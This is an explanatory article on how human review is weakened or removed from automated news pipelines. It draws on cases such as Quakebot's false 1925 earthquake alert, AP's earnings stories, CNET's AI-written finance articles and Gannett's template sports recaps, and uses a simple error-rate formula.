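# How Human Review Gets Quietly Removed from Automated Content Pipelines

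## What does a human check do, and in what ways can it disappear?

A content pipeline is the series of steps from source material, through machine writing and checking, to publication and any later correction. Publishers have run such pipelines since the 2010s, first to report numerical data, such as company earnings and earthquake readings, and later to produce summaries, explanatory articles and podcasts.

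In human review, a person checks an item against its sources before publication and has the power to change it or stop it. An editor who reads without the sources can fix a clumsy sentence but will usually miss a wrong number, and an editor who reads after publication can only correct mistakes already published. The software runs without this step and produces the same kind of page sooner and at lower cost, so readers cannot tell from the page whether anyone reviewed it.

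### One item, from source to correction

On 21 June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had actually happened in 1925. The story came from Quakebot, a program that turns official earthquake alerts into short posts, and its history shows what each step of a pipeline can and cannot catch.

The source data came from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that issues the alerts. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had tried to update the record of the 1925 earthquake, according to iMediaEthics, a news site that covers press errors. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* reports that the notification software changed the year to 2025 and sent out an alert at 4:49 p.m. The data provider is best placed to catch a mistake at this step, because everyone further along has only the provider's figures.

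The next step was generation. Quakebot put the USGS data through fixed questions about magnitude, location and depth and built a post from the answers, according to *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). This step catches no errors, so a wrong year in the data still produces a grammatical sentence.

Automated checks are rules in the software that block or flag an item. Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles* describes Quakebot's checklist, which covered where the earthquake was and whether it was big enough to be news. Such rules can catch a missing field or an impossible value, but only if somebody anticipated the problem. A rule rejecting future dates would have stopped the 1925 story, but presumably nobody had foreseen the need for one.

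A human reviewer can notice a wrong date without a rule for it. *California earthquake alarm sounded*, a BBC report, says that newsrooms across the country received the same alert in 2017, but few acted on it because it was dated 29 June 2025. It is hard to tell from outside whether an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* approved Quakebot's version or no editor saw it. The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. However, Business Insider had reported in 2014 that the program published a post by itself when a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Los Angeles, and the *Los Angeles Times* described the tweet it deleted in 2017 as "automated".

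After publication, the only safeguard left is somebody noticing the error. The *Los Angeles Times* marked its story as erroneous at 4:55, only six minutes after the alert, but a large earthquake that nobody felt is an easy error to notice. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the mistake. In May 2015, a USGS seismologist quickly deleted several false California earthquakes, but a fault in the distribution software kept the deletion notices from subscribers. USGS was still issuing false alerts in March 2026, when a bot at the *Sacramento Bee* turned a batch of them into published reports (SFist, *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work*, 2026).

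### Templates and language models

Quakebot uses templates, filling fixed sentence patterns with figures from a data feed according to rules that people wrote. In *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos (2019) compares the simplest template systems to Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill the gaps in a prewritten story. Errors in a template system can come from the data or the rules. A faulty rule affects every item that uses it, which makes the fault fairly easy to find and fix.

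The investigative newsroom ProPublica used such a system to write profiles of 52,000 American schools. Most of the early drafts contained errors, usually figures in the wrong part of the story, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers changed the code to prevent the same errors from recurring. In 2015, *The New York Times* produced an article whose text changed with the reader's location, using data on 2,478 counties. Its editors worked on the prewritten blocks and checked how the sentences read together in different arrangements. In both cases, people reviewed the system more than the individual items. This is defensible for templates, because the program can only assemble sentences that somebody has already approved. But it gives no protection against bad data, as the 1925 earthquake showed.

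A language model is an AI system that composes text from patterns it learned in training, not from a fixed list of sentences. Nothing in this method guarantees that a statement has a source, so the model can produce a fabrication, which is an invented fact, quotation or source (many writers say "hallucination"). CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?* describes tools that made up authors and titles, or invented quotations from real books.

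Some of these errors are close to the truth, which makes them harder to see. In 2026, *The New York Times* corrected a story because it had presented an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as a quotation from him. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that case and another, in which a tool belonging to the newspaper chain McClatchy merged the experiences of different women in a story about sexual assault allegations. Neither error involved an odd figure or an impossible date, so a reviewer has to compare the story with the original interview or document to find it.

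Correcting one fabrication also does little to prevent another in the next item. A template rule stays fixed once it is repaired, but a language model that got one quotation wrong may get a different one wrong tomorrow, in a way that no earlier draft would have suggested. Reading a few hundred drafts and then trusting the system worked well enough for ProPublica, but it is a much weaker guarantee with a language model.

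### Five ways to lose the check

A publisher may phase out review after a trial. According to Nieman Reports, Associated Press editors read every automated earnings story during the first quarter, but the agency later released most such stories unread.

Other pipelines never had a human check before publication. USGS posts most of its information on American earthquakes automatically once it meets set quality standards, and seismologists review it afterwards. The agency argues that stricter standards would delay or block reports of real earthquakes. That is a reasonable position for a warning service, and the agency states it openly. An official told iMediaEthics that after the 1925 alert, the agency added a step in which a person confirms automatic alerts.

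Review can also disappear when a publisher gets finished content or a generating tool from an outside supplier, because each side may assume that the other does the checking. The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a bought-in summer supplement that recommended books that do not exist. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that, according to the newspaper's owner, nobody there had reviewed the supplement.

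Higher volume and staff cuts reduce the review each item gets, even if nobody decides to reduce it. McClatchy laid off three of the four editors at the *Idaho Statesman* in September 2026, after introducing a tool that produces AI versions of its reporters' articles (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). The remaining editor could have less time per item even if the company's review policy stayed the same.

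The last way, and the hardest to see from outside, is nominal review, which a policy or label promises but nobody does, or somebody does too lightly to catch errors. The technology site CNET told readers that an editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" its machine-written finance articles, according to *CNET pauses its practice of writing news articles with AI*. CNET later corrected 41 of the 77 articles, as Engadget reported in *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Loose language makes nominal review harder to spot, because even a person who presses "publish" forty times an hour is arguably "in the loop". CJR observes that nearly everyone in the industry agrees on keeping a human in the loop, but that what this means in practice is unclear.

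Review becomes nominal when it normally fails to catch mistakes, so a single miss does not make it nominal. In April 2012, for example, a real check failed when a USGS seismologist examined a mislocated California earthquake, did not recognise the mistake and reissued the report as reviewed. The agency deleted it about eleven minutes later.

### Why nobody hears about it

"Quietly" means that readers, and often staff, are not told that the check has been removed or weakened. Fortune (2023) noted that CNET's readers had to click on an article's byline to learn that software had helped write it. The chief executive of the *Sun-Times*'s owner conceded that readers had not been clearly told that the section came from outside the newsroom, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. Mills Rodrigo reports that journalists at the *Sacramento Bee* found out about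 McClatchy's tool when an editor asked one of them to review a machine-made summary of their own piece.

These are single cases, but newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly machine-written. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Both findings depend on the detector's accuracy, though its known rate of false alarms is far below 9%. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Readers who do not know that a machine wrote an article have no reason to ask whether a person checked it.

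A policy can outlast the practice it describes. One policy that Russell and colleagues quote requires staff to verify AI-generated material for accuracy before using it, and that requirement would stay on the website whether or not anyone did so.

Readers mostly have to guess whether a person has checked AI output. In a survey across six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people thought journalists "always" or "often" check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among those who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. The answers follow people's opinion of the press, as one would expect when so few have seen the checking done.

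### How many errors get out

Two quantities decide how much a human check is worth: how many of the items somebody reads, and how good the reading is. The second is the catch rate, the share of serious errors in the items read that a reviewer finds. Suppose a pipeline produces N items and a share p of them contain a serious error. Reviewers read a share r of the items, picked at random, and catch a share d of the errors in what they read. They then stop r × d of the faulty items, and the rest go out:

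Serious errors published = N × p × (1 − r × d)

Take 1,000 items, of which 5% contain a serious error, so that 50 faulty items enter the queue.

| Share reviewed (r) | Catch rate (d) | Errors caught | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0 | 50 |
| 100% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 20% | 80% | 8 | 42 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 40 |

If the articles contain 50 errors, careful review of every article misses 10. If the publisher carefully reviews only a fifth of the articles, 42 errors get published. If it reviews everything but catches only one error in five, 40 do. Nominal review of everything can therefore be about as weak as careful review of a fifth, but only a publisher that reviews everything can truthfully tell readers that an editor looks at every article.

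The figures are illustrative, and real values of p are hard to find. Russell and colleagues read 100 articles that their detector had labelled AI-generated and found at least one fabricated claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written. These results are not an estimate of p, because they include any fabricated claim, however minor, and only claims that remained after whatever checking the newspapers had done.

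The formula also shows why volume matters. If the staff who could carefully read all 1,000 items receive 10,000 instead, they can read only a tenth of them. At the same catch rate of 80%, they stop 40 of 500 faulty items, so published errors rise from 10 to 460 while output grows only tenfold. If the staff skim all 10,000 instead, r stays at 100% but d falls.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that items are selected at random. Editors who know where errors tend to occur will do better than it suggests by reading those items first. Template systems also do better, because catching one error in a sample can lead to a repaired rule that removes many others. With a language model, catching an error mostly fixes only that error.

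A publisher can easily count r, but it seldom knows d and can't work it out from the number of errors its reviewers catch. In the table's last row, the reviewers caught 10 errors and missed 40. If only 1.25% of the items had been faulty and the catch rate had been 80%, they would have missed two or three errors but still caught 10, so a manager's monthly tally would be the same.

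## How did automated finance articles lose their human check?

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency that supplies stories to newspapers and websites, stopped reading most of its automated earnings stories in October 2014, as it had told customers months earlier it hoped to do. CNET nominally reviewed every machine-written finance article it published from November 2022 and put an editor's name on each, but the editors evidently missed many errors, and CNET had to correct more than half of the articles. AP's stories still seem to have been more accurate, even though AP came to review almost none of them, mostly because of work that people did before the software wrote anything.

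### How AP stopped reading

An earnings story covers how much a company made in the last quarter and whether that beat analysts' forecasts. AP's reporters used to write about 300 of these each quarter, a job one of them compared to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis". An annotated example in Nieman Reports gives the target as 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of the company's press release. Reporters did the calculations by hand, which Lou Ferrara, AP's managing editor for business news, thought had "potential for error", according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*.

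AP replaced this routine with the work of two suppliers. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a financial data company, collected the figures AP wanted from company filings, press releases and share prices and put them into a feed. Wordsmith, a template program from Automated Insights, turned each set of figures into a story of 150 to 300 words.

Nieman Reports describes how Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor, worked out Wordsmith's rules with her colleagues. A business reporter has a general idea of when a result is far from the forecast, but Wordsmith needed an exact range for what counted as a large gap and a rule for whether a missed forecast belonged in the headline. It used a fixed set of words and phrases that followed AP's stylebook.

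Ferrara began testing automation in December 2012. The first stories appeared in July 2014, and people checked all of them. A team of five reporters worked on the project, and journalists compared each draft with the company's press release, looking for everything from spelling mistakes to wrong calculations. In *AP's robot-written stories have arrived*, Beaujon reports Ferrara's comment that some stories went out just as the software had filed them and others had "bugs here and there". Staff logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the program, according to Patterson's account in The Verge's *AP's 'robot journalists' are writing their own stories now*.

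In October the stories began to go out on the wire, AP's feed to its customers, "without human intervention". AP had announced its plan in June 2014, when Colford wrote in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that staff would check each report at first and that the agency hoped to move to spot checks once it had solved the problems. Tom Kent, AP's standards editor, recommended the same steps in the same order to other newsrooms in a 2015 ethics checklist for MediaShift.

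By January 2015, AP was publishing more than 3,000 automated earnings stories a quarter, ten times the old number. It estimated that automation had freed about 20% of the business desk's time and said that nobody had lost a job.

AP journalists still covered some companies. At the start of 2015, The Verge reported, they added their own reporting to the coverage of 120 companies, including Apple and Coca-Cola, and monitored another 180 in case they needed a follow-up. Ten more, among them Citigroup and Wells Fargo, stayed outside the automated system because their results were too complicated for it. For the 300 companies on the first two lists, though, journalists usually improved or corrected the automated story after it was published, rather than reviewing it beforehand.

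### How accurate were the unread stories?

Patterson told White in an interview for *Automated earnings stories multiply* that AP had "far fewer errors" than when people wrote the reports, and that nearly all the remaining mistakes came from a number somebody had entered wrongly at the start. Lisa Gibbs, AP's business editor, told Diakopoulos that the error rate was lower than with human reporters. In September 2015, Patterson said two published errors had been traced to the algorithm. AP had probably published more than 10,000 automated stories by then.

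All this is plausible, because software with the right figures and rules does not mistype or miscalculate. But AP was judging its own project, and Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact error figures. Nobody outside AP seems to have measured the stories' accuracy.

The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If output grows tenfold, the rate has to fall by 90% just to keep the number of published mistakes the same. The known errors are also only the ones that somebody noticed, which depends on who is reading. AP had not previously covered 57% of the companies in the automated programme, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). Readers will complain about a wrong figure for Apple within minutes, but they might never complain about one for a small snack maker in Phoenix. AP's tally therefore probably misses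 a larger share of the errors in the automated stories than in the 300 manual ones, which covered companies that AP had thought worth a reporter's time.

Economists Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied how the stories affected trading in the shares of 2,433 mostly small companies whose earnings AP had not previously covered. AP added companies to the system in stages, so the researchers could compare those that already had automated stories with those that did not yet have them. Simmons (2017) reports that once coverage of a company began, trading in its shares in the two days around an earnings announcement rose by 11% on average. An earlier version of the study had put the increase at about 38%. The market in these shares also became deeper, meaning that investors could buy or sell more of them without moving the price.

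The study measured trading, not whether the stories were accurate, but it helps show what harm an error might do. Professional traders already had the figures from the company's press release, hours before AP's story came out. DeHaan thinks the extra trading came from ordinary investors, according to the Foster School of Business's *I, Robot Journalist*. Without a professional data service, these investors would struggle to spot a wrong number and may well trade on it.

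### Bad data: Netflix and the 1925 earthquake

On 15 July 2015 AP published a story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". Netflix had done better than analysts expected, as Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* explained the same day. The company had just split its stock, replacing each old share with seven new ones. AP's story compared the profit of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. The forecast for a new share was about 4 cents.

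The same mismatch affected the share price. AP reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the beginning of the year, a line that Business Insider's *Humans: 1, Robots: 0* quoted. The price had actually roughly doubled. If a share rises from $100 to $200 and then splits seven for one, each new share is worth $200 ÷ 7, or $28.57, which is 71% less than $100. The calculation was correct, but the result was meaningless because the data that Wordsmith received did not reflect the split.

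Patterson said it was wrong to blame automation for this kind of error: "If the data's bad you get a bad story." Bad data did cause the error, but the editors who read every story in 2014 had been checking the data as well as the wording. An editor with any interest in business would have questioned a 71% fall in Netflix's share price. AP had removed that check, and Wordsmith had no automatic warning for strange values to replace it. A rule that held back any story with a very large price change would have caught the mistake, though it would have delayed some stories and required somebody to review them.

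AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online because other outlets had already republished it. A human-written AP report from the same day also got the split wrong, placing it in the previous week. Liedtke's *Correction: Thriving Netflix story* fixed that error.

Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* program that reported a 1925 earthquake as news in 2017, relied on a feed with less human checking than AP's. Analysts at Zacks prepared AP's figures, whereas the earthquake alerts were automatic. The US Geological Survey (USGS) emails carried a warning that no seismologist had reviewed them, according to Claims Journal (2017), and the false earthquake never appeared on the agency's website, so anyone who checked the site before publishing would have had good reason to wait.

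USGS announced on Twitter shortly after the alert that it was false, but its email subscribers didn't get a correction until about an hour after the original message, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). A newsroom that relied only on the emails would have left the story up for that hour.

Nieman Reports reported in 2015 that the newspaper's reporters reviewed Quakebot's stories before publishing them, which is consistent with the newspaper's later statement that an editor saw every post. If somebody did review the 1925 story, they let through an item that an unhurried reader could have disproved in a minute. Tow Center's *For News Organizations*, part of a 2016 guide to automated journalism, had already cited Quakebot as an example of errors getting through even though people approved each story. Quakebot's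 main advantage was that it could get a story online in under five minutes, and a reviewer who looks for a second source slows that down.

### When is it reasonable to stop reading?

AP's decision looks defensible for routine results. Wordsmith worked from templates, and its figures came from professional analysts. Editors read every automated story for a full quarter, and the faults they found led to lasting fixes. Human writers continued to cover companies with complicated results. Each automated story ended with a line naming Automated Insights and Zacks.

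Templates would not have been enough without good data. PollyVote, an academic project that forecasts American elections, published 21,928 automated posts in English and German between April and November 2016 without anyone reading them first. Its template system was much like AP's, but a program copied the figures from other websites and went wrong whenever one of those sites was down or changed its layout. Columbia Journalism Review's *Computational Campaign Coverage* (2017) reports that the researchers did not measure the error rate but expected it to be high, and that most errors came from the source data. The researchers repaired the software and left the faulty posts online so that visitors could follow its progress. This was reasonable for an experiment, but a news agency could hardly do the same.

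AP met this problem when it tried to extend automation to lower-division college sports. Coaches often enter the game statistics, and nobody verifies them strictly, so the data contained errors. Tow Center's *Limitations* reports that Ferrara said the project was more complicated than expected. Despite its experience with automated earnings stories, AP could not simply reuse that system with less reliable data.

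AP's editors read every story during a trial that lasted one quarter. Companies report once a quarter, so the editors saw roughly one story per company. This tested ordinary results well, but it couldn't test events that didn't happen during the trial. Netflix split its stock a year after the editors began reading and nine months after they stopped. Some check has to continue for rare events like this, either a person reading a sample or a rule that flags strange values. AP's mistake was to stop reading unusual stories when it stopped reading ordinary ones. The Tow Center guide describes AP as using occasional spot checks, but it is unclear how many stories these covered, and a small random sample would probably have missed the Netflix story.

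### What CNET knew before it published

CNET had published technology news for more than 25 years when its machine-written articles became a scandal. Red Ventures, a marketing company backed by private equity, had bought it for $500 million in 2020. Red Ventures publishes pages designed to rank highly in Google searches and fills them with affiliate links, which earn it a fee when a reader clicks one and signs up for a product. In January 2023, The Verge cited industry estimates of about $250 per credit card sign-up and a 2021 *New York Times* article that put the figure as high as $900.

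The machine-written articles suited this business. They answered questions people type into search engines, such as "What Is Zelle and How Does It Work?", and appeared in a section that earned money from financial products. Such a page must attract readers to earn a fee, but the fee does not depend on whether its explanation of interest rates is correct.

Red Ventures knew about the tool's weaknesses before CNET began publishing the tool's articles in November 2022. *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* (Sato, 2023), an investigation for The Verge, describes a meeting that October where executives reviewed internal test results. The tool always produced a draft faster than a human writer, but the draft took much longer to edit than a staff writer's copy. It tended to write plausible sentences that were wrong, and it copied language from its training texts.

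One person at the meeting, speaking anonymously, told Sato that the executives "were well aware of the fact that the AI plagiarized and hallucinated". Red Ventures ignored The Verge's questions, and CNET did not respond when Futurism, an online technology publication, asked about the same allegations. The account is still fairly convincing, because CNET later had to correct its articles for both faults.

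The finding about editing time matters most for the human check. If an AI draft needs much more editing than a colleague's, an editor who gives both the same attention is checking the AI draft too lightly. A full edit would also have used some of the time the tool saved. There is little sign that CNET had editing time to spare. It published up to 12 of the articles in a day, and The Verge reported that the 2022 layoffs had hit several departments, including the copy team.

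In its label, CNET nevertheless promised readers a thorough edit and fact-check, and Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, later described the reviewer as an editor with expertise in the topic, according to B&T's *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles*. Few CNET staff outside the small finance team knew how the work was done, and former staff told The Verge that they sometimes could not tell the AI articles from their colleagues' writing. Colleagues could not act as a second check on articles they did not know were AI-written. Rae Hodge, a senior editor, alleged in a farewell email that AI-written text was also going out unlabelled in a cybersecurity newsletter, with errors that "could cause direct harm to readers".

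### The $10,300 mistake

Futurism revealed in January 2023 that CNET had been publishing machine-written articles with little notice to readers. It then read some of them closely. Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) concentrated on an explanation of compound interest, which is interest that a saver also earns on earlier interest. Mind Matters (2023) reproduces the passage, in which the tool gave a formula and then an example. Written out more clearly, the standard formula is:

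Final balance = deposit × (1 + r ÷ n)^(n × t)

Here r is the yearly interest rate, n is the number of times a year that the bank adds interest, and t is the number of years. For $10,000 at 3%, with interest added once a year, the balance after one year is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. The saver's earnings are the balance minus the deposit:

$10,300 − $10,000 = $300

CNET's article said readers would "earn $10,300". That figure was the balance after a year, including the original deposit, which may be how the mistake got past an editor. Anyone who repeated the multiplication would have got $10,300 and seen no error. The mistake was the word "earn", and only a reader who thought about the sentence's meaning would notice that it implied their savings would double in a year. Testing would probably have caught the same mistake in a template.

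Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* lists four more errors from the same article. A second example again confused balance with earnings. The CNET article wrongly said that one-year certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings account, add interest only once a year. It also misstated what a borrower would pay on a five-year car loan at 4%.

The last error was confusing two ways to state an interest rate, which led to bad advice. The annual percentage rate (APR) leaves out the effect of compounding during the year, and the annual percentage yield (APY) includes it. The gap is small on the savings account in the example. If the bank compounded the 3% monthly, the saver would earn $304.16, an APY of 3.04%. But the gap grows with the rate. An APR of 24% with monthly compounding is equivalent to an APY of 26.8%, a difference that is useful to readers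 of a site that earns money from credit cards.

A good editor can miss one mistake, but five in a single introductory article suggest that nobody who knew the subject had checked it against a reliable source. Gizmodo was more sympathetic, explaining that an editor can usually assume a writer has tried to get the facts right, but has to question every phrase of an AI draft, which is a different and more tiring job. People also tend to check a machine less closely when it seems reliable, and fluent prose makes it seem so. Both points may explain why CNET's editors missed the errors, but Red Ventures had heard in October that the drafts needed more work than usual.

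### Corrections, a defence and a pause

Guglielmo responded in a post, describing the articles as an experiment and stressing that a human editor had reviewed each one. Less than an hour after the post went live, CNET attached a correction of more than 160 words to the compound-interest article, according to Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*. Futurism had alerted CNET to some of the errors beforehand. CNET then put a notice on nearly all the AI articles saying that it was reviewing them for accuracy.

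That review produced the 41 corrections, which affected 53% of the articles. Guglielmo said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that the others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names or vague wording. The number in each group is unclear. All 41 articles had been through the original edit, which had not fixed these faults.

In some corrections, CNET replaced copied phrases that it described as "not entirely original". According to Engadget, CNET said that either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copied text. Futurism had pointed to an article on overdraft fees with wording nearly identical to an earlier piece in Forbes Advisor. Where the editor was at fault, this is very direct evidence that the review was nominal, because CNET had a tool for a problem that Red Ventures knew about and the person responsible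 for the article had not used it correctly.

Guglielmo gave a fuller defence later in January in CNET's *CNET Is Testing an AI Engine*, where she pointed out that the trial was small. According to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*, the articles made up about 1% of CNET's content and came from an engine the company had designed itself, "not ChatGPT". CNET would start again when it was confident that the tool and its editing would "prevent both human and AI errors". Her earlier post, quoted in *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist*, had presented the trial as a way to find out whether the technology could help CNET's busy staff.

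Trying a new tool on 1% of output is sensible, and AP also published stories while still testing. But Red Ventures' October tests weaken Guglielmo's argument, because they had already largely answered the questions CNET's trial was supposed to answer.

Before CNET, Red Ventures had published AI-written articles about credit cards on Bankrate and CreditCards.com, which also earn money from financial products. One CNET employee told The Verge that several had appeared on sister sites before CNET's staff heard about the plan. One Bankrate article had carried a human writer's byline since May. After the scandal broke, the site changed the byline to an AI author without changing the text. If the new byline was accurate, the article had credited the wrong author for about eight months. There seems to be no public count of Bankrate's corrections comparable to CNET's, and Red Ventures refused to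 answer The Verge's questions about its tools.

Red Ventures told staff at an internal meeting in late February 2023 that it was preparing to end the pause and use the tool again soon, as The Verge confirmed in March. Guglielmo had moved to a new role. In the same week, CNET laid off around a dozen people, about 10% of its public masthead, according to a CNET employee quoted by Nieman Lab (2023). So the company was reducing its editorial staff while preparing to produce more drafts that needed heavy editing.

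### The two pipelines compared

| | AP earnings stories, from 2014 | CNET finance articles, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Figures prepared by analysts at Zacks | "Publicly available facts", in CNET's description |
| Generation method | Wordsmith templates | In-house AI engine that composed text freely |
| Testing | Trials from December 2012, then a quarter in which people checked every story | Internal tests that revealed false statements and copied language |
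| Error logging | Staff sent errors to Automated Insights, which changed the program | Full audit, but only after an outsider found errors |
| Disclosure | A line at the end of each story naming the software and data companies | A note behind the byline, until Futurism's report |

Both companies found many errors in testing. Automated Insights could fix the errors in AP's template permanently, so the articles needed less checking each week. Red Ventures had no template to fix. It could try to improve the tool in general, and according to Sato's source it did try to reduce plagiarism, but someone would still have to check every claim in every article. The test results were a reason to add human review, but CNET seems to have given the articles a normal edit or less.

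AP's stories were also easier to review than CNET's because of their input data. An editor could check an earnings story by comparing a handful of figures with one press release. An article about compound interest has no single source document, so the editor has to find a source for each claim or know the subject well. The check AP dropped was therefore quick and had few errors left to catch. CNET's articles badly needed the review it promised, but that review was slow.

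AP's disclosure was better, though not especially good. The line at the end of each story was in plain view and did not promise review by an editor. But it named two companies that most readers had never heard of, and according to the Tow Center guide, people probably would not understand from it that software had written the text. It also did not mention that the story had probably been published without anyone reading it first.

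CNET had a pipeline like AP's. Every morning it published two articles on the day's mortgage and refinancing rates, with the same structure and slightly different phrasing. A former employee told The Verge that Red Ventures had used Wordsmith for such articles for at least a year and a half, and that staff called it "Mortgotron". Because the articles only put a few figures into a fixed template, they probably needed little reading once somebody had tested the system. They ran under the byline of Justin Jaffe, the managing editor of CNET's finance section. The byline linked to a separate author page that contained only his mortgage stories.

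## Who checked the sports reports, product reviews and supplements that suppliers sent?

AP's editors read every one of its earnings stories for a quarter before AP decided to stop. A publisher that buys finished articles from a supplier may never make that decision. If each side relies on the other to read the articles, no one sets up a check in the first place. The same misunderstanding can arise between departments of a single company.

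### High school games by template

In August 2023 Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, began publishing short reports of high school games from Lede AI, a small Ohio company. Its co-founder Jay Allred explained the method in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The results came from ScoreStream, a service that often gets them from fans. The software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, picked a prewritten template to match, and filled in the teams and scores. Allred said a person had written every word in advance and two more people had checked it, though Futurism called the method generative AI.

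On 18 August the *Columbus Dispatch*, a Gannett paper, described a football game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind". A soccer report the next day said that Worthington Christian had beaten Westerville North 2–1. It printed WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT, two placeholders the software had failed to fill, instead of the team nicknames, as Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports. Other stories gave the date of the game several times in a few paragraphs, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*.

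The stories looked worse when compared because they repeated the same phrases. The Washington Post's *Gannett Halts AI-Written Sports Recaps After Readers Mocked the Stories* (2023) describes a search that found "avoided the brakes and shifted into victory gear" in more than a dozen local newspapers. Futurism found "a suffocating defense" in reports from four publishers, only one of which was Allred's own company.

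Nobody seems to have found a wrong score in Lede AI's reports. The unfilled blanks were a programming fault, which Allred blamed on custom code his company had written in a hurry for the Gannett launch. Either a rule that held back any story containing an underscore or a person reading the first sentence would have stopped that report.

The clichés were a fault of style and were much older. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Allred, counted more than 140 articles from that year with the "close encounter" phrase or something like it in the *Richland Source*, the Ohio newsroom where Lede AI began. Allred agreed that the phrase had been in the system for years. So it had passed whatever checks Lede AI made on its templates, perhaps because the checkers read each sentence once, while readers saw it repeatedly.

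Some phrases are partly style and partly factual claim. In all four of Futurism's "suffocating defense" examples, the losing side scored nothing, so the software apparently chose the phrase because of a zero in the data. But a team can also fail to score because it plays badly or because of heavy rain. The template, written by people who hadn't watched the game, turned a number into a claim about how the game went.

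Allred's main defence was that the content is "accurate as long as the data is accurate", and he considered the data very accurate. This is fair for the scores, but AP had already found mistakes in results entered by college coaches, and results entered by fans may be no better. With this defence, Allred also shifts responsibility to ScoreStream, a third organisation that had no part in writing the story.

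In Allred's own newsroom of ten people, an editor on the night desk could call coaches and build on the Lede AI brief. Gannett launched the service in six or seven large markets at once. Lede AI promised on its website to write hundreds of briefs in seconds and publish them "to your website automatically" (Awful Announcing, 2023). If a publisher uses the product as advertised, no editor reads the briefs before they are published.

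The *Dispatch*'s ethics page required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Axios and The Washington Post both asked Gannett whether anyone had reviewed the recaps before publication, and it didn't answer either of them. It is hard to imagine an editor approving the first sentence of the soccer report, which is strong evidence that nobody had read it. Gannett may have had few people left to review the recaps. It had shed nearly half its workforce since a 2019 merger, according to Axios, and had recently closed a chain of suburban weeklies that covered local sport around Columbus.

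Gannett paused the service at the end of August and added a note to stories saying they had been updated "to correct errors in coding, programming or style". Futurism found that some Gannett papers were still publishing similar pieces after the announcement. Lede AI deleted the phrases people had mocked. Allred said this was "as simple as taking them out", the same advantage AP had with its templates. He also asked what would have happened if the stories had been arrest reports.

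Gannett, since renamed USA Today Co., was making a much firmer promise by March 2025. Several of its papers near Boston were using a tool called Espresso to turn community announcements into articles, and a spokesperson told GBH News that there was "human oversight at every step". A note under the articles said journalists had helped gather, review, edit and publish the information. The articles also carried the byline of a real reporter, Beth McDermott.

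This is a better arrangement than the one in 2023, because one newsroom is responsible for the check and an editor can compare each draft with a single announcement. But Espresso is a generative tool, so its mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than an unfilled blank. The company's general promise of oversight is also weak evidence, because its *Dispatch* had a verification rule in 2023 and published the soccer report anyway.

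### An editor who had nothing to correct

The sports broadcaster ESPN began publishing AI-written recaps of women's soccer and professional lacrosse in September 2024. According to Front Office Sports, the company said from the start that a human editor would review each one.

That weekend Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups and an Olympic gold medal, played her last professional match, a 4–1 defeat for the San Diego Wave. She took a penalty kick, and afterwards she took off her boots in the middle of the pitch and waved tearfully to the crowd. ESPN's 215-word recap praised one of her teammates but did not mention Morgan. ESPN added her about twelve hours later, according to Awful Announcing (2024), which could not tell whether the editor had missed the omission or thought it unimportant.

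Everything in the recap may well have been true. An editor who compared it with the match statistics would then have found nothing to correct, because the statistics did not show that this was Morgan's farewell. Checking a text against its sources catches false statements, but the editor has to know the subject to notice what both leave out. ESPN had a writer who did, Jeff Kassouf, and the menu beside the recap linked to his separate ESPN article about Morgan's evening.

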